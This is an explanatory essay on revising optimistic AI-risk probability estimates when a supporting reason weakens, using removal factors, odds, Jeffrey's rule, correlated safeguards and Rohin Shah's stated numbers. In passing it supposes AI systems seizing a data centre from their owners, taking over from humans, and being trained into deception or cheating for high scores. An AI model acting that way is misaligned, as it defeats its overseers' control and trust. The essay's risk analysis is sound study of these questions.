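# How optimistic AI risk estimates should move when one supporting reason is undermined

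## What can a low estimate of AI risk rest on?

An estimate of AI risk is a probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated kind before a stated date. Published estimates vary widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, thinks 10% "not unreasonable". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports much lower estimates from its expert panel. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel puts the chance of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

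A low estimate of AI risk usually rests on reasons, and if one of them turns out to be weaker than the person holding it thought, the estimate should go up. We can ask how far it should rise without settling whether the original estimate was right. The answer depends mostly on what else supported the low estimate.

### The outcome and the deadline

These estimates are popularly called "P(doom)", but the term doesn't specify an outcome or a date, so two people can compare their numbers without finding out whether they disagree. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, recommends tying a forecast to something measurable and setting a deadline.

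Both choices change the number a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of the population within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death might not qualify, because it killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades. "Extinction" in the same tournament meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Philosophers often draw the lines elsewhere. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems rule but leave people much private freedom. It counts only the first three as failures to survive, and notes that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability.

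Even within one group of experts, an estimate can be much lower when the outcome is defined more severely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel's figure for the 10% catastrophe by the same year is the 2% already mentioned. The study *Prioritizing risks from AI* defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a better than 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. The difference in definitions may explain much of the gap between those judgments and the panel's 0.3% by 2030.

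The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together skeptics about AI risk and people more worried about it. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) was 0.12%. Their median was 30% for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. We can call all these outcomes "AI catastrophe" as long as we state the definition and date for each number. An optimistic estimate is a low probability of AI catastrophe, with its definition and date stated. Someone who holds one may still be pessimistic about jobs, fraud or democracy.

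In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which their newsletter reposted in autumn 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated model or method supports such probabilities, and that their precision misleads policymakers. This is a serious objection to basing policy on the estimates. It is a weaker objection to checking whether a person's estimates fit their own reasons, because even a badly founded estimate can be consistent or inconsistent with those reasons.

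### Probability, odds and suppositions

An event with a probability of 1% is as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of a hundred. Odds express the same likelihood by comparing the chance that the event happens with the chance that it does not. So 1% is odds of 1 to 99, 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. For rare events, the probability and the odds are nearly equal. Odds are easier to use when revising an estimate, because new evidence multiplies them.

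A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the example of estimating how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, rather than how likely a crash is overall. Forecasters call this kind of estimate a conditional forecast. It need not mean that one event causes the other. Crashes might be more common after Democratic wins only because a slump that was already under way had helped the Democrats win.

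A low overall estimate of AI risk can hide a high conditional one. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, but say it would be 20% if human-level AI arrived by 2040. These estimates are consistent if the person thinks there is at most a 5% chance of human-level AI arriving by then.

### Seven reasons for a low estimate

The simplest reason for a low estimate is that human-level AI is far off. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert who was asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" People who argue this way, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, typically hold that making language models larger will not enable them to plan, so human-level AI will require a new design.

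Others care less about when advanced AI arrives and more about whether progress towards it is gradual, which they expect it to be. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations with five relatively optimistic researchers, all of whom seemed to expect this. One of them, Rohin Shah, explained that gradual progress need not be slow in calendar time. He meant that nobody would have a system twice as able as a human for a few months and then suddenly deploy one ten thousand times as able.

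Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected developers to notice problems and fix them. He thought AI systems would probably fail in survivable ways before they failed in fatal ones, and that researchers would presumably learn from the survivable failures instead of just working around them.

A fourth reason is that AI will have no motive to harm anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. The standard reply is that a system may develop motives nobody gave it, because almost any goal gives it some reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

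A low estimate can also rest on how hard it would be to kill everyone. People live on small islands, in deserts and deep in forests, and an attacker would need a lot of resources to reach them all and would gain very little. Armies and governments would also fight back, quite possibly before an AI system had secured the factories, mines and power stations it would need to keep running without people.

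Institutions may also respond in time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some members of its expert panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster reached the 10% threshold. The strongest version of this hope is an outright ban on more powerful systems. The usual worry about a ban is that developers are in a race that none of them can leave unilaterally.

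The last reason is that new technology spreads slowly through society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large effects will take decades, because firms and public bodies have to build applications, adopt them and reorganise around them. They later extend the argument to AI that improves itself in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reasoning that many limits on its power lie outside the system. They attach no probability to these claims. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

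These reasons support a low estimate in different ways. Gradual progress helps only by giving developers and governments time to prevent a disaster. An AI system without hostile motives could still help a terrorist make a pathogen, and Swoboda and colleagues treat accident and misuse as one pathway to disaster and AI with goals of its own as another. The fact that some people live on remote islands is a good reason to doubt literal extinction, a weaker reason to doubt the death of one person in ten, and almost no reason to doubt a loss of political control.

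### One support among several, or the only one

In principle, a low estimate of AI risk can rest on a single reason. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, its goals keep it from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them. They read the first broadly, so that it excludes any AI able to destroy humanity, whether the system acts for itself or terrorists use it.

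A low estimate of AI risk can rest on a single defeater, which is a reason that would block every route to AI catastrophe if it were true and that the estimate mainly depends on. Because of the second condition, whether a reason is a single defeater depends on what else the person holding it believes as well as on its content.

Two people may both give a low estimate of AI risk because they think human-level AI is far off. The first thinks such AI is unlikely before 2100, but she also thinks that if it came sooner, developers would catch most of the faults, governments would step in after the first serious accident, and an attack on humanity would probably fail. The second has never thought much about what human-level AI would do, because he does not expect there to be any. If pressed, he might admit that the prospect alarms him. The distance of human-level AI is one support among several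 for her, but a single defeater for him. In a survey, they would give the same number and might well write down the same reason. The difference would show only if somebody asked them to suppose that human-level AI will arrive in ten years.

The reasons that can support a low estimate also depend on the deadline. A low estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 could rest almost entirely on human-level AI being far off. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and they note that doubts about language models may be better evidence about the next few decades than about millennia.

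Relying on a single defeater can be reasonable. If a patient has a pain in her side and her chart records that her appendix was removed, her doctor needs no second reason to rule out appendicitis. That one reason is more useful than five weak ones would be, but it leaves the doctor vulnerable to an error in the chart.

### Two ways for evidence to count against a belief

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, his term for anything that makes a conclusion no longer justified. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion false. A single defeater in the sense above is also a defeater in Pollock's sense, because it makes the expectation of catastrophe no longer justified.

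Suppose a doctor has ruled out appendicitis because the patient's chart records that her appendix was removed. A scan showing a swollen appendix would directly contradict the doctor's conclusion. Suppose instead that a nurse finds that the chart belongs to another patient with the same name, so the doctor can learn nothing about this patient from it. The mix-up isn't evidence of appendicitis, but the doctor should now take appendicitis more seriously, because the only reason for ruling it out is gone. How seriously depends on the patient's pain, her age and whatever else the doctor knows.

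The same holds for AI. If an AI system tried to seize a data centre and hold it against its owners, that would be direct evidence of danger. A demonstration that present methods can reach human level would mainly weaken the belief that human-level AI is far off. It would undermine an optimistic estimate based on that belief, because the belief would support the low number less than its holder had thought. The estimate should then rise towards whatever the remaining considerations support, which may be 2% or 40%. Some events would both provide direct evidence of danger and undermine a reason for optimism.

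On Pollock's account, a conclusion survives as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, so someone with several reasons for a conclusion can lose one and still hold it. But this rule applies to conclusions that a person either accepts or does not, and an estimate of 1% is a matter of degree. McGrath, another philosopher of justification, also counts a reduction in the degree of support as a form of defeat. If losing a reason should raise someone's estimate from 1% to 3%, they can still truthfully say that catastrophe is unlikely, but an estimate left at 1% would be too low by a factor of three.

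### Two people who say 1%

Ana and Ben each think there is a 1% chance that, in some five-year period before 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. Ana has five reasons. She thinks human-level AI is far off, developers will fix the faults they find, AI systems will have no motive to do harm, killing on such a scale is very hard, and governments will act in time. We assume for now that losing any one of these reasons would leave the other four as strong as before. Ben has only the first reason. He is confident that there will be no human-level AI before 2100, so he has never needed an opinion on the other four.

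Then both read the same evidence and are persuaded that human-level AI is probably less than ten years away. The evidence doesn't cover how such systems would behave or what governments would do. A week later, a pollster asks for their estimates, and each says 1% again. What estimate should each have given?

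## How far should an estimate move when one reason is weakened?

Ana's estimate should roughly double, to about 2%, and by the same arithmetic Ben's should rise to at least the tens of percent. How high Ben's should go depends on what he thinks human-level AI would do.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

We can treat each reason for a low estimate as a safeguard, meaning something that would prevent the catastrophe by itself if it held. A catastrophe then happens only if every safeguard fails. A safeguard can be something people do, such as catching faults before they release a system, or a fact about the world, such as human-level AI being too hard to build this century.

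Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare humanity's four routes to survival to a series of tosses with biased coins. Humanity tosses the coins one at a time, survives if any lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. The probability of destruction is the product of each coin's chance of landing tails, given that the earlier ones did. Someone who gives each route a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 90% per route, the chance of destruction is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%.

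The chance attached to each coin supposes that the earlier coins have already landed tails. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of a similar calculation, multiplying conditional probabilities like these requires no assumption of independence. But we do need independence to take a safeguard out. If the safeguards are independent, the chance that one fails is the same whatever happens to the others, so we can delete it from the product and leave the other numbers alone. Keeping that assumption for now, we can write

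estimate = r × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

where each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, and r is the chance of catastrophe if all of them fail. We can call r the underlying risk. To begin with, suppose that r is 100%, so that catastrophe is certain once nothing is left to stop it.

Striking out a reason means no longer counting on it at all. Its chance of failing, f, becomes 1, which divides the estimate by the old f. A reason's removal factor is how many times larger the estimate becomes when we strike out that reason and keep the rest. For independent safeguards, it is 1/f. A safeguard with a 60% chance of working has a 40% chance of failing, so its removal factor is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

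Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all put the risk at 1%. Ana has five safeguards and thinks each is 60% likely to be enough. Ben has only one, and he is 99% confident in it. Cara has four safeguards of unequal strength.

| | Chance that each safeguard works | Estimate | Estimate with one safeguard struck out | Removal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% for each of five | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| Ben | 99% | 1% | 100% | 100 |
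| Cara | 90%, 60%, 50%, 50% | 1% | 10% without the 90% safeguard; 2.5% without the 60% one; 2% without either 50% one | 10; 2.5; 2 |

Ana thinks each of her five safeguards has a 40% chance of failing, and her estimate is low only because all five would have to fail together. Ben's estimate is low because he is nearly certain of one thing.

If the underlying risk is 100%, the removal factors behind a 1% estimate must multiply to 100. (Ana's multiply to 98 because her exact estimate is 1.02%.) If the reasons are equally strong, each has a removal factor of 10 when there are two reasons, 4.6 when there are three, 2.5 when there are five and 1.6 when there are ten. So a person with a low estimate must rely heavily on her reasons as a whole, but if she has many, she can rely only a little on each.

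How far Cara's estimate should move depends on which reason the evidence weakens, so counting her reasons is not enough. She has four, nearly as many as Ana, but her estimate rises to 10% if she loses the strongest and only to 2% if she loses one of the weakest.

Even Ana's estimate rises a lot if she keeps losing reasons. It goes from 1% to 2.6%, then to 6.4%, 16%, 40% and finally 100%. Each loss multiplies the estimate by 2.5, so the first adds less than two percentage points and the last adds 60.

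Nuclear engineers have used a measure like the removal factor for decades. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined the "risk achievement worth" of a safety feature, which reflects how much the feature matters to keeping a plant's risk at its present level. It is usually calculated as the risk with the feature out of action divided by the normal risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the head of the US nuclear regulator, that a group of components can be significant for risk even if no single member is. Similarly, an inspector who checked Ana's reasons one at a time, and found that none had a removal factor above 2.5, might miss that together they hold the risk down about a hundredfold.

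The product is also correct only if every safeguard protects against every catastrophe, and many do not. Suppose that half of someone's 1% estimate comes from AI systems pursuing goals of their own and half from people misusing AI, and that her belief that AI will lack hostile motives is a 60% safeguard against the first danger only. Removing it raises the first risk from 0.5% to 1.25% and leaves the risk from misuse at 0.5%. Her total becomes 1.75%, so the removal factor is 1.75 instead of 2.5. When there are several routes to disaster, we have to multiply along each route and then add the results, without counting any outcome twice.

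### What is left when every safeguard fails

So far Ben's estimate has jumped to 100%, which is hard to believe. The jump comes from assuming that catastrophe is certain once the listed safeguards have failed. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the coin-toss method, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that a list of safeguards may leave some out. For example, many powerful AI systems with conflicting goals might stop one another from taking over. People would then survive even though nobody had halted AI progress, given the systems good goals or kept them all under supervision. Dung concludes that the product of the failure chances is only an upper bound on the risk.

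He also rejects completing the list with a last safeguard called "anything else", because he doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of a collection of scenarios they have not thought of. This is a real difficulty, so r will often be the least certain number in the calculation. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that uncertainty about the options and the possible states of the world affects any estimate of this kind. But leaving r out in effect sets it at 100%, which is a much bolder guess than most optimists would make if asked.

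Suppose instead that the underlying risk is 30%. With the same safeguards, Ana and Ben each start from about 0.3%. Removing one safeguard raises Ana's estimate to 0.8%, while removing his single safeguard raises Ben's to 30%. The removal factors are still 2.5 and 100, but Ben's estimate has only returned to the underlying risk. The same is true of any estimate that "collapses" when its single defeater is removed. Someone who thinks that human-level AI would probably be harmless can therefore stop believing that it is far off and still think that catastrophe is unlikely.

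To keep his estimate at 1% while accepting an underlying risk of 30%, Ben needs to be only 96.7% confident in his safeguard, which then has a removal factor of 30. For anyone with a single defeater, the removal factor is the underlying risk divided by the current estimate.

After losing his own reason, Ben can use Ana's other four reasons to limit the rise in his estimate only if they were already lowering it, or if he has since learned something new in their favour. Suppose he says that developers will fix the faults, that governments will act, and so on, and that his estimate should therefore rise only to 2.6%, like hers. He may be right, but if he believed all this from the start, and was also 99% sure that human-level AI was far off, his original estimate should have been 1% of 2.6%, or about one in 3,900.

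### The same rule in odds

Some reasons for optimism are evidence rather than safeguards. Someone might be reassured, for example, by how often people have wrongly predicted disaster from new technology. Those false alarms don't prevent anything, so it makes no sense to ask how likely they are to "work". Bayes' theorem is the natural tool for weighing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an odds form of the theorem, in which the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. It is above 1 when the evidence favours the hypothesis and below 1 when the evidence counts against it.

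The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* works through the case of Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% of people use heroin. Joe tests positive on a test that correctly flags 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The result multiplies his odds of being a user by the likelihood ratio, 95/10 or 9.5. His odds rise from 3:97 to 28.5:97, which is a probability of 22.7%.

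Now suppose the laboratory discovers that it tested somebody else's sample. The positive result is no longer evidence about Joe, so we divide his odds by the 9.5 that we multiplied them by earlier, which returns his probability to 3%. We can remove any reason this way, by dividing the odds by its likelihood ratio. The ratios for the remaining evidence stay the same, provided that the pieces of evidence are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

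A reason for optimism has a likelihood ratio below 1, so removing it means dividing the odds of catastrophe by that ratio, which raises them. Someone might put the risk at 1% and think the record of false alarms is 0.4 times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. If she discards that reason, her odds rise from 1:99 to 2.5:99, and her estimate rises to just under 2.5%. When probabilities are low, losing a safeguard with a 40% chance of failing has almost the same effect, raising an estimate of 1% to 2.5%.

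At higher probabilities, adjusting the odds and multiplying the probability give noticeably different answers. If the same person had started at 30%, dividing her odds by 0.4 would take her to 52%, while multiplying her probability by 2.5 would take her to 75%. If she had started at 50%, multiplying would give an impossible 125%. So a removal factor worked out at 1% shouldn't be applied to an estimate that is already high.

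Arbital's *Bayes' rule* also describes taking logarithms of the odds, so that multiplying becomes adding. If one unit is a factor of ten, going from even odds to an estimate of 1% takes about two units of reassurance. An optimist could then list what each reason contributes and check the total. A reason worth half a unit cuts the odds about threefold, and if it fails, she can subtract it without reworking the others.

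### When a reason weakens but does not fail

Evidence rarely destroys a reason outright. More often it lowers someone's confidence in the reason, and we then need the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If the underlying risk is again 100%, the risk is zero when Ben's safeguard works and catastrophe is certain when it fails. Ben thinks the safeguard has a 99% chance of working and a 1% chance of failing, so the weighted average is 1%.

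When Ben's confidence changes, he can keep the risk within each case as it was and change only the weights. This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new estimate = q × (risk if the safeguard works) + (1 − q) × (risk if it fails)

Here q is the new confidence in the safeguard. If Ben's confidence falls from 99% to 95%, his estimate rises from 1% to 5%. If Ana's confidence in one of her safeguards falls from 60% to 50%, her estimate rises from 1.02% to 1.28%. Ben's estimate is multiplied by five and Ana's by only 1.25, even though she lost ten points of confidence and he lost four. This is because the estimate rises in proportion to the safeguard's chance of failure, which went from 1% to 5% for Ben and from 40% to 50% for Ana.

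So a very confident person has to be careful about small doubts. If Ben's confidence that disaster will be avoided drops from 99% to 95%, his estimate of the chance of disaster rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%. The drop is easy to mistake for a minor concession because 99% and 95% both mean "almost certainly".

Suppose the evidence about timing leaves Ana and Ben each with 20% confidence that there will be no human-level AI before 2100. The chance that this safeguard fails is now 80%. That is double Ana's old figure, so she should say 2%. Ben should say 80% if the underlying risk is 100%, and 24% if it is 30%. When they both repeated 1% to the pollster, Ana was too low by a factor of two and Ben by a factor of at least 24.

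Jeffrey's rule applies only if the evidence changes how likely the cases are without changing the risk within each case. This condition is easy to break, and news about timing may break it. The case "human-level AI arrives before 2100" includes arrival in ten years and in seventy, and the earlier date may well be more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare.

Suppose Dan thinks there is a 95% chance that human-level AI won't arrive before 2100, a 1% chance that it will arrive within ten years, and a 4% chance that it will arrive later in the century. He puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 40% if it arrives early, 15% if it arrives late, and zero if it doesn't arrive. His estimate is then 0.4% plus 0.6%, or 1%, and his average risk given arrival is 20% (1% divided by 5%). New evidence changes his probabilities to 20% for no arrival, 60% for early arrival and 20% for late arrival.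 If he uses only the two cases "arrives" and "doesn't arrive", he will multiply 80% by his old 20% and get 16%. If he keeps the three cases separate, he will get 24% plus 3%, or 27%. The two-case estimate is too low because most of the added probability went to early arrival, which is more dangerous, and the old 20% average doesn't reflect that.

### Percentage points and ratios

When Ana removes one safeguard from her estimate, it rises by 1.5 percentage points, to two and a half times its original size. An optimist who wants to seem steady will quote the percentage-point increase, while a critic will quote the ratio.

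The two measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient with a headache, aches and fatigue, who has a 3% chance of Lyme disease and a 27% chance of flu. When she turns out to have a fever too, the chance of Lyme disease rises to about 13% and the chance of flu to about 89%. The fever multiplies the chance of Lyme disease by more (4.2 times, against 3.3 for flu), but it adds far more percentage points to the chance of flu. Philosophers disagree about whether either measure correctly captures the strength of evidence.

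The ratio of someone's new estimate to their old one is a better guide to whether they have responded to evidence than the difference in percentage points, at least when the probabilities are low. Evidence multiplies odds, so the same evidence produces a small change in points for someone who starts low and a large one for someone who starts near the middle. Moving from 50% to 52% is a trivial revision, but moving from 1% to 3% triples the estimate and requires fairly strong evidence.

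The difference matters more for deciding what to do, because it determines how much expected harm the change adds. The person in the coin-toss example who gives each of four safeguards a 90% chance of working starts with a risk of 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider that much confidence inappropriate, but for someone who had it, losing an entire safeguard would multiply the risk by ten and still leave it at only 0.1%. If the government was right to ignore the risk at the lower figure, it might still be right to ignore it at the higher one. But even a small difference can matter when the stakes are high. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so Ana's extra 1.5 percentage points correspond to some 12 million expected deaths.

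The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly thought that decisions are best made by looking at the effect on overall risk, such as how often a reactor core would be damaged, and that its importance measures help when this effect is hard to calculate. A removal factor can likewise show what an estimate depends on, but a government can't use it to work out how much to spend.

### Evidence about the evidence

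The calculations so far start from a new level of confidence in a reason. They don't show how someone should arrive at that level after learning that the support for the reason was faulty. Under the standard Bayesian rule, conditionalization, a person who learns something for certain adopts the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that it was true. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg found a puzzle in applying rules of this kind to undercutting evidence.

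*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg’s Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber, 2014) gives an example of an undermined reason. Sophia thinks there is a 10% chance that a sock is red. She looks at the sock and it appears red, so her confidence rises to 90%. Then she learns that the lighting makes all socks look red. Her confidence should fall back to 10%.

Jeffrey's rule seems to forbid this. Before Sophia looked, she treated the lighting and the sock's colour as independent, since odd lighting gave her no reason to expect one colour over another. If looking changes only her confidence that the sock is red, the two remain independent under the rule, because it changes the probabilities of "red" and "not red" but not any probability conditional on them, including that of odd lighting. Learning about the lighting therefore doesn't affect her confidence that the sock is red, which stays at 90%.

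Huber blames the description of what Sophia learned, rather than Jeffrey's rule, which Weisberg blamed. If the only thing that changed was her confidence about the colour, she has no idea why it changed. It might have been eyesight, hearsay or a lapse of reason, so she has no cause to worry about the lighting. The puzzle disappears if we include the lighting among the possibilities she revises when she looks, or suppose that it was never independent of the others. Miller (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, pointing out that an experience usually changes our confidence in many things at once, and that Jeffrey's rule need not preserve independence between each of those things and a possible underminer.

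Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, proposes a different rule, designed for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory, such as a theory about the lighting. Huber replies that this is just Jeffrey's rule applied to a finer set of possibilities. Either way, a person has to keep track of what her confidence came from, because the final number doesn't show this.

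Suppose Ben was 60% confident that there would be no human-level AI before 2100. Then he read a study in which AI systems failed badly at long-range planning, and his confidence rose to 99%. Years later he learns that the researchers scored the test wrongly. The scoring error is not itself evidence that human-level AI is near, so if Ben remembers only that he is 99% sure, he may stay at 99%, which would be Sophia's mistake. If he remembers why he is 99% sure, he will go back to 60%. His estimate of catastrophe then becomes 40% if the underlying risk is 100%, or 12% if it is 30%.

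Recording evidence as "the study reported that the systems failed" instead of "the systems failed" helps guard against the mistake. The report is still a fact after the error is discovered, and Ben can reconsider how much weight to give it. Miller doubts that this solves the puzzle in general, because a belief about how things appeared can also turn out to be unreliable. For example, Ben might have misremembered the study. But the advice covers many ordinary cases, where the error lies in what someone inferred from an accurate record.

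Before anyone found the error, Ben could have noticed how heavily his estimate depended on the study. He put his chance of being wrong about human-level AI at 40% if the study was worthless, but at only 1% overall. Those figures are consistent only if he thought the study had at most a 2.5% chance of being worthless, since 2.5% of 40% is already 1%. Few people would say they trusted a single study that much if asked directly.

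## What if the reasons are not independent?

Ana got her 1% by multiplying five 40% chances of failure. That calculation is right only if the failure of one safeguard would not make the others more likely to fail, which is hard to believe of her list. If AI progress turned out to be very fast, developers would have less time to find faults, governments would have less time to pass laws, and human-level AI would not be far off. Slow progress is therefore a shared assumption, one that several reasons depend on, so they tend to fail together if it is false. People can rely on a shared assumption without listing it.

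### Five safeguards and one assumption

Suppose Ana thinks slow progress is 75% likely, and each of her safeguards has a 70% chance of working if progress is slow and a 30% chance if it is fast. For a given speed of progress, the safeguards are independent, and the underlying risk is 100%. She still gives any single safeguard a 60% chance of working, the weighted average of 70% and 30%, but her estimate of catastrophe is no longer 1%.

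| | If progress is slow (75% likely) | If progress is fast (25% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given safeguard fails | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.24% | 16.8% | 4.4% |

So Ana should have said 4.4% from the start. About 96% of that risk comes from the case where progress is fast. If she learns that progress is fast, her estimate should rise to 16.8%, and if she learns that it is slow, it should fall to 0.24%. If the underlying risk were 30%, her overall estimate would be 1.3%, and it would rise to 5% if she learned that progress is fast.

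It takes very little dependence to do this. The chance that any two safeguards both fail is 19%, compared with 16% if they were independent, a correlation of only 0.125. Across five safeguards, that slight tendency to fail together more than quadruples the risk. If the safeguards always all worked or all failed, the risk would be 40%. So knowing that Ana has five reasons, each 60% reliable, isn't enough to tell whether her estimate should be 1% or 40%.

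When reasons are dependent, the effect of losing one also depends on how it is lost. Suppose Ana was counting on a regulator to act in time, and she discovers that it has no legal power over AI companies. This is unrelated to the speed of progress, so she drops that safeguard and keeps the other four as they were. Her estimate rises from 4.4% to 6.6%, a removal factor of 1.5. Suppose instead that the regulator has the power, tries to act, and fails. Such failures are more common when progress is fast, so Ana should raise her probability of fast progress from 25% to 44% and lower her confidence in each remaining safeguard from 60% to 52.5%. Her estimate then rises to 11%, a factor of 2.5. If the safeguards were independent, either discovery would multiply her estimate by 2.5.

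This makes it risky to test an estimate by removing one reason at a time. Learning that progress is fast would nearly quadruple Ana's estimate. But each of her removal factors is now 1.5, lower than when the safeguards were independent, so the estimate looks sturdier than it did then.

Ana might see the table and still insist on 1%. If she keeps the figures of 70% and 30%, she has to be about 95% confident that progress will be slow, and learning that it won't be would multiply her estimate by 17. Her position would then be close to Ben's, even though she still has five reasons.

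### Rohin Shah's two numbers

Rohin Shah, one of the relatively optimistic researchers mentioned earlier, gave enough numbers in 2019 for us to check a real estimate this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by pursuing its own goals against people. He was assuming that the AI safety field vanished but that its past work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. He set no deadline and left out other dangers, such as misuse.

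His main reason was that AI would improve gradually and developers would fix problems as they appeared. He also expected more capable systems to become easier to understand, because they would use human concepts such as objects, causes and deception. He doubted the classic arguments for danger, many of which depend on the idea that an AI system is a goal attached to a general intelligence that could serve any goal. He thought trained systems were more like bundles of rules of thumb. When Shah summarised the conversation for his newsletter, he added that developers had little reason to race recklessly, since a slightly bigger share of power was not worth a higher risk of extinction.

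In the same summary, he called three of these four reasons "quite weak" if takeoff was discontinuous, meaning that AI leapt from below human level to far above it. The exception was his doubt about the classic picture of an AI system. A leap would weaken the others because it would leave no survivable failures to learn from, and the new system might be past the stage of using human concepts before anyone had studied it. Racing would also make more sense if the winner could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

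Asked about a jump from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, Shah guessed a 70% chance of doom, "maybe more". He said he endorsed this number even less than most of his others. If p is his probability of such a leap, then

10% = p × 70% + (1 − p) × (risk if there is no leap)

The last term cannot be negative, so p can be at most 10/70, or about 14%. It reaches 14% only if gradual progress carries no risk. If gradual progress carries a 5% risk, p must be below 8%.

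Shah's numbers are therefore consistent only if he was at least 86% confident that there would be no leap, which fits his remark that gradual takeoff was much more likely. But his 10% then depended heavily on that one belief, and losing it would have multiplied his estimate by seven (and his odds by 21). He seems to have known this. When AI Impacts asked how much he relied on each argument, he said that gradual takeoff was the biggest and "definitely a crux".

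The 14% is approximate. Shah later said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95% instead of 90%, which would move the ceiling to 29% or 7%. The 70% also applies to an extreme leap, so he could have thought smaller jumps more likely than 14% if he also thought them less dangerous.

About five months after the conversation, Shah reread it and decided that he had put the emphasis in the wrong place. Most of his optimism came from broader considerations, that there would be warning signs researchers would not ignore and that the arguments for AI risk were not conclusive. The more specific reasons mattered mainly as examples of how things might go well.

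This changes what his estimate rested on, but the reasons still share the assumption that progress will be gradual, because warning signs have to arrive before the disaster. Gaps in the arguments for risk are a more independent reason for optimism. But Shah had said that a leap in AI progress would make one of those arguments, which compares humans facing advanced AI to ants facing humans, look more accurate.

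### What Shah has said since

The 2023 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* placed Shah "somewhere in the middle", worried about what could go wrong but not convinced there were very strong reasons to expect it. He now leads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety and alignment of advanced AI. In a second 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026, he still considered a catastrophe from AI with unintended goals plausible but unlikely, for "a few different disjunctive reasons".

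His main reason was that no argument he had seen showed such a catastrophe to be the likely outcome. He agreed that companies might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them. But the training tasks last a month at most, and he thought this would more naturally teach a system to cheat for a high score within that time than to plan a takeover of the world. He still expected many problems to show up early enough for people to work on them. He took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because he worried about systems whose reasoning people could no longer follow.

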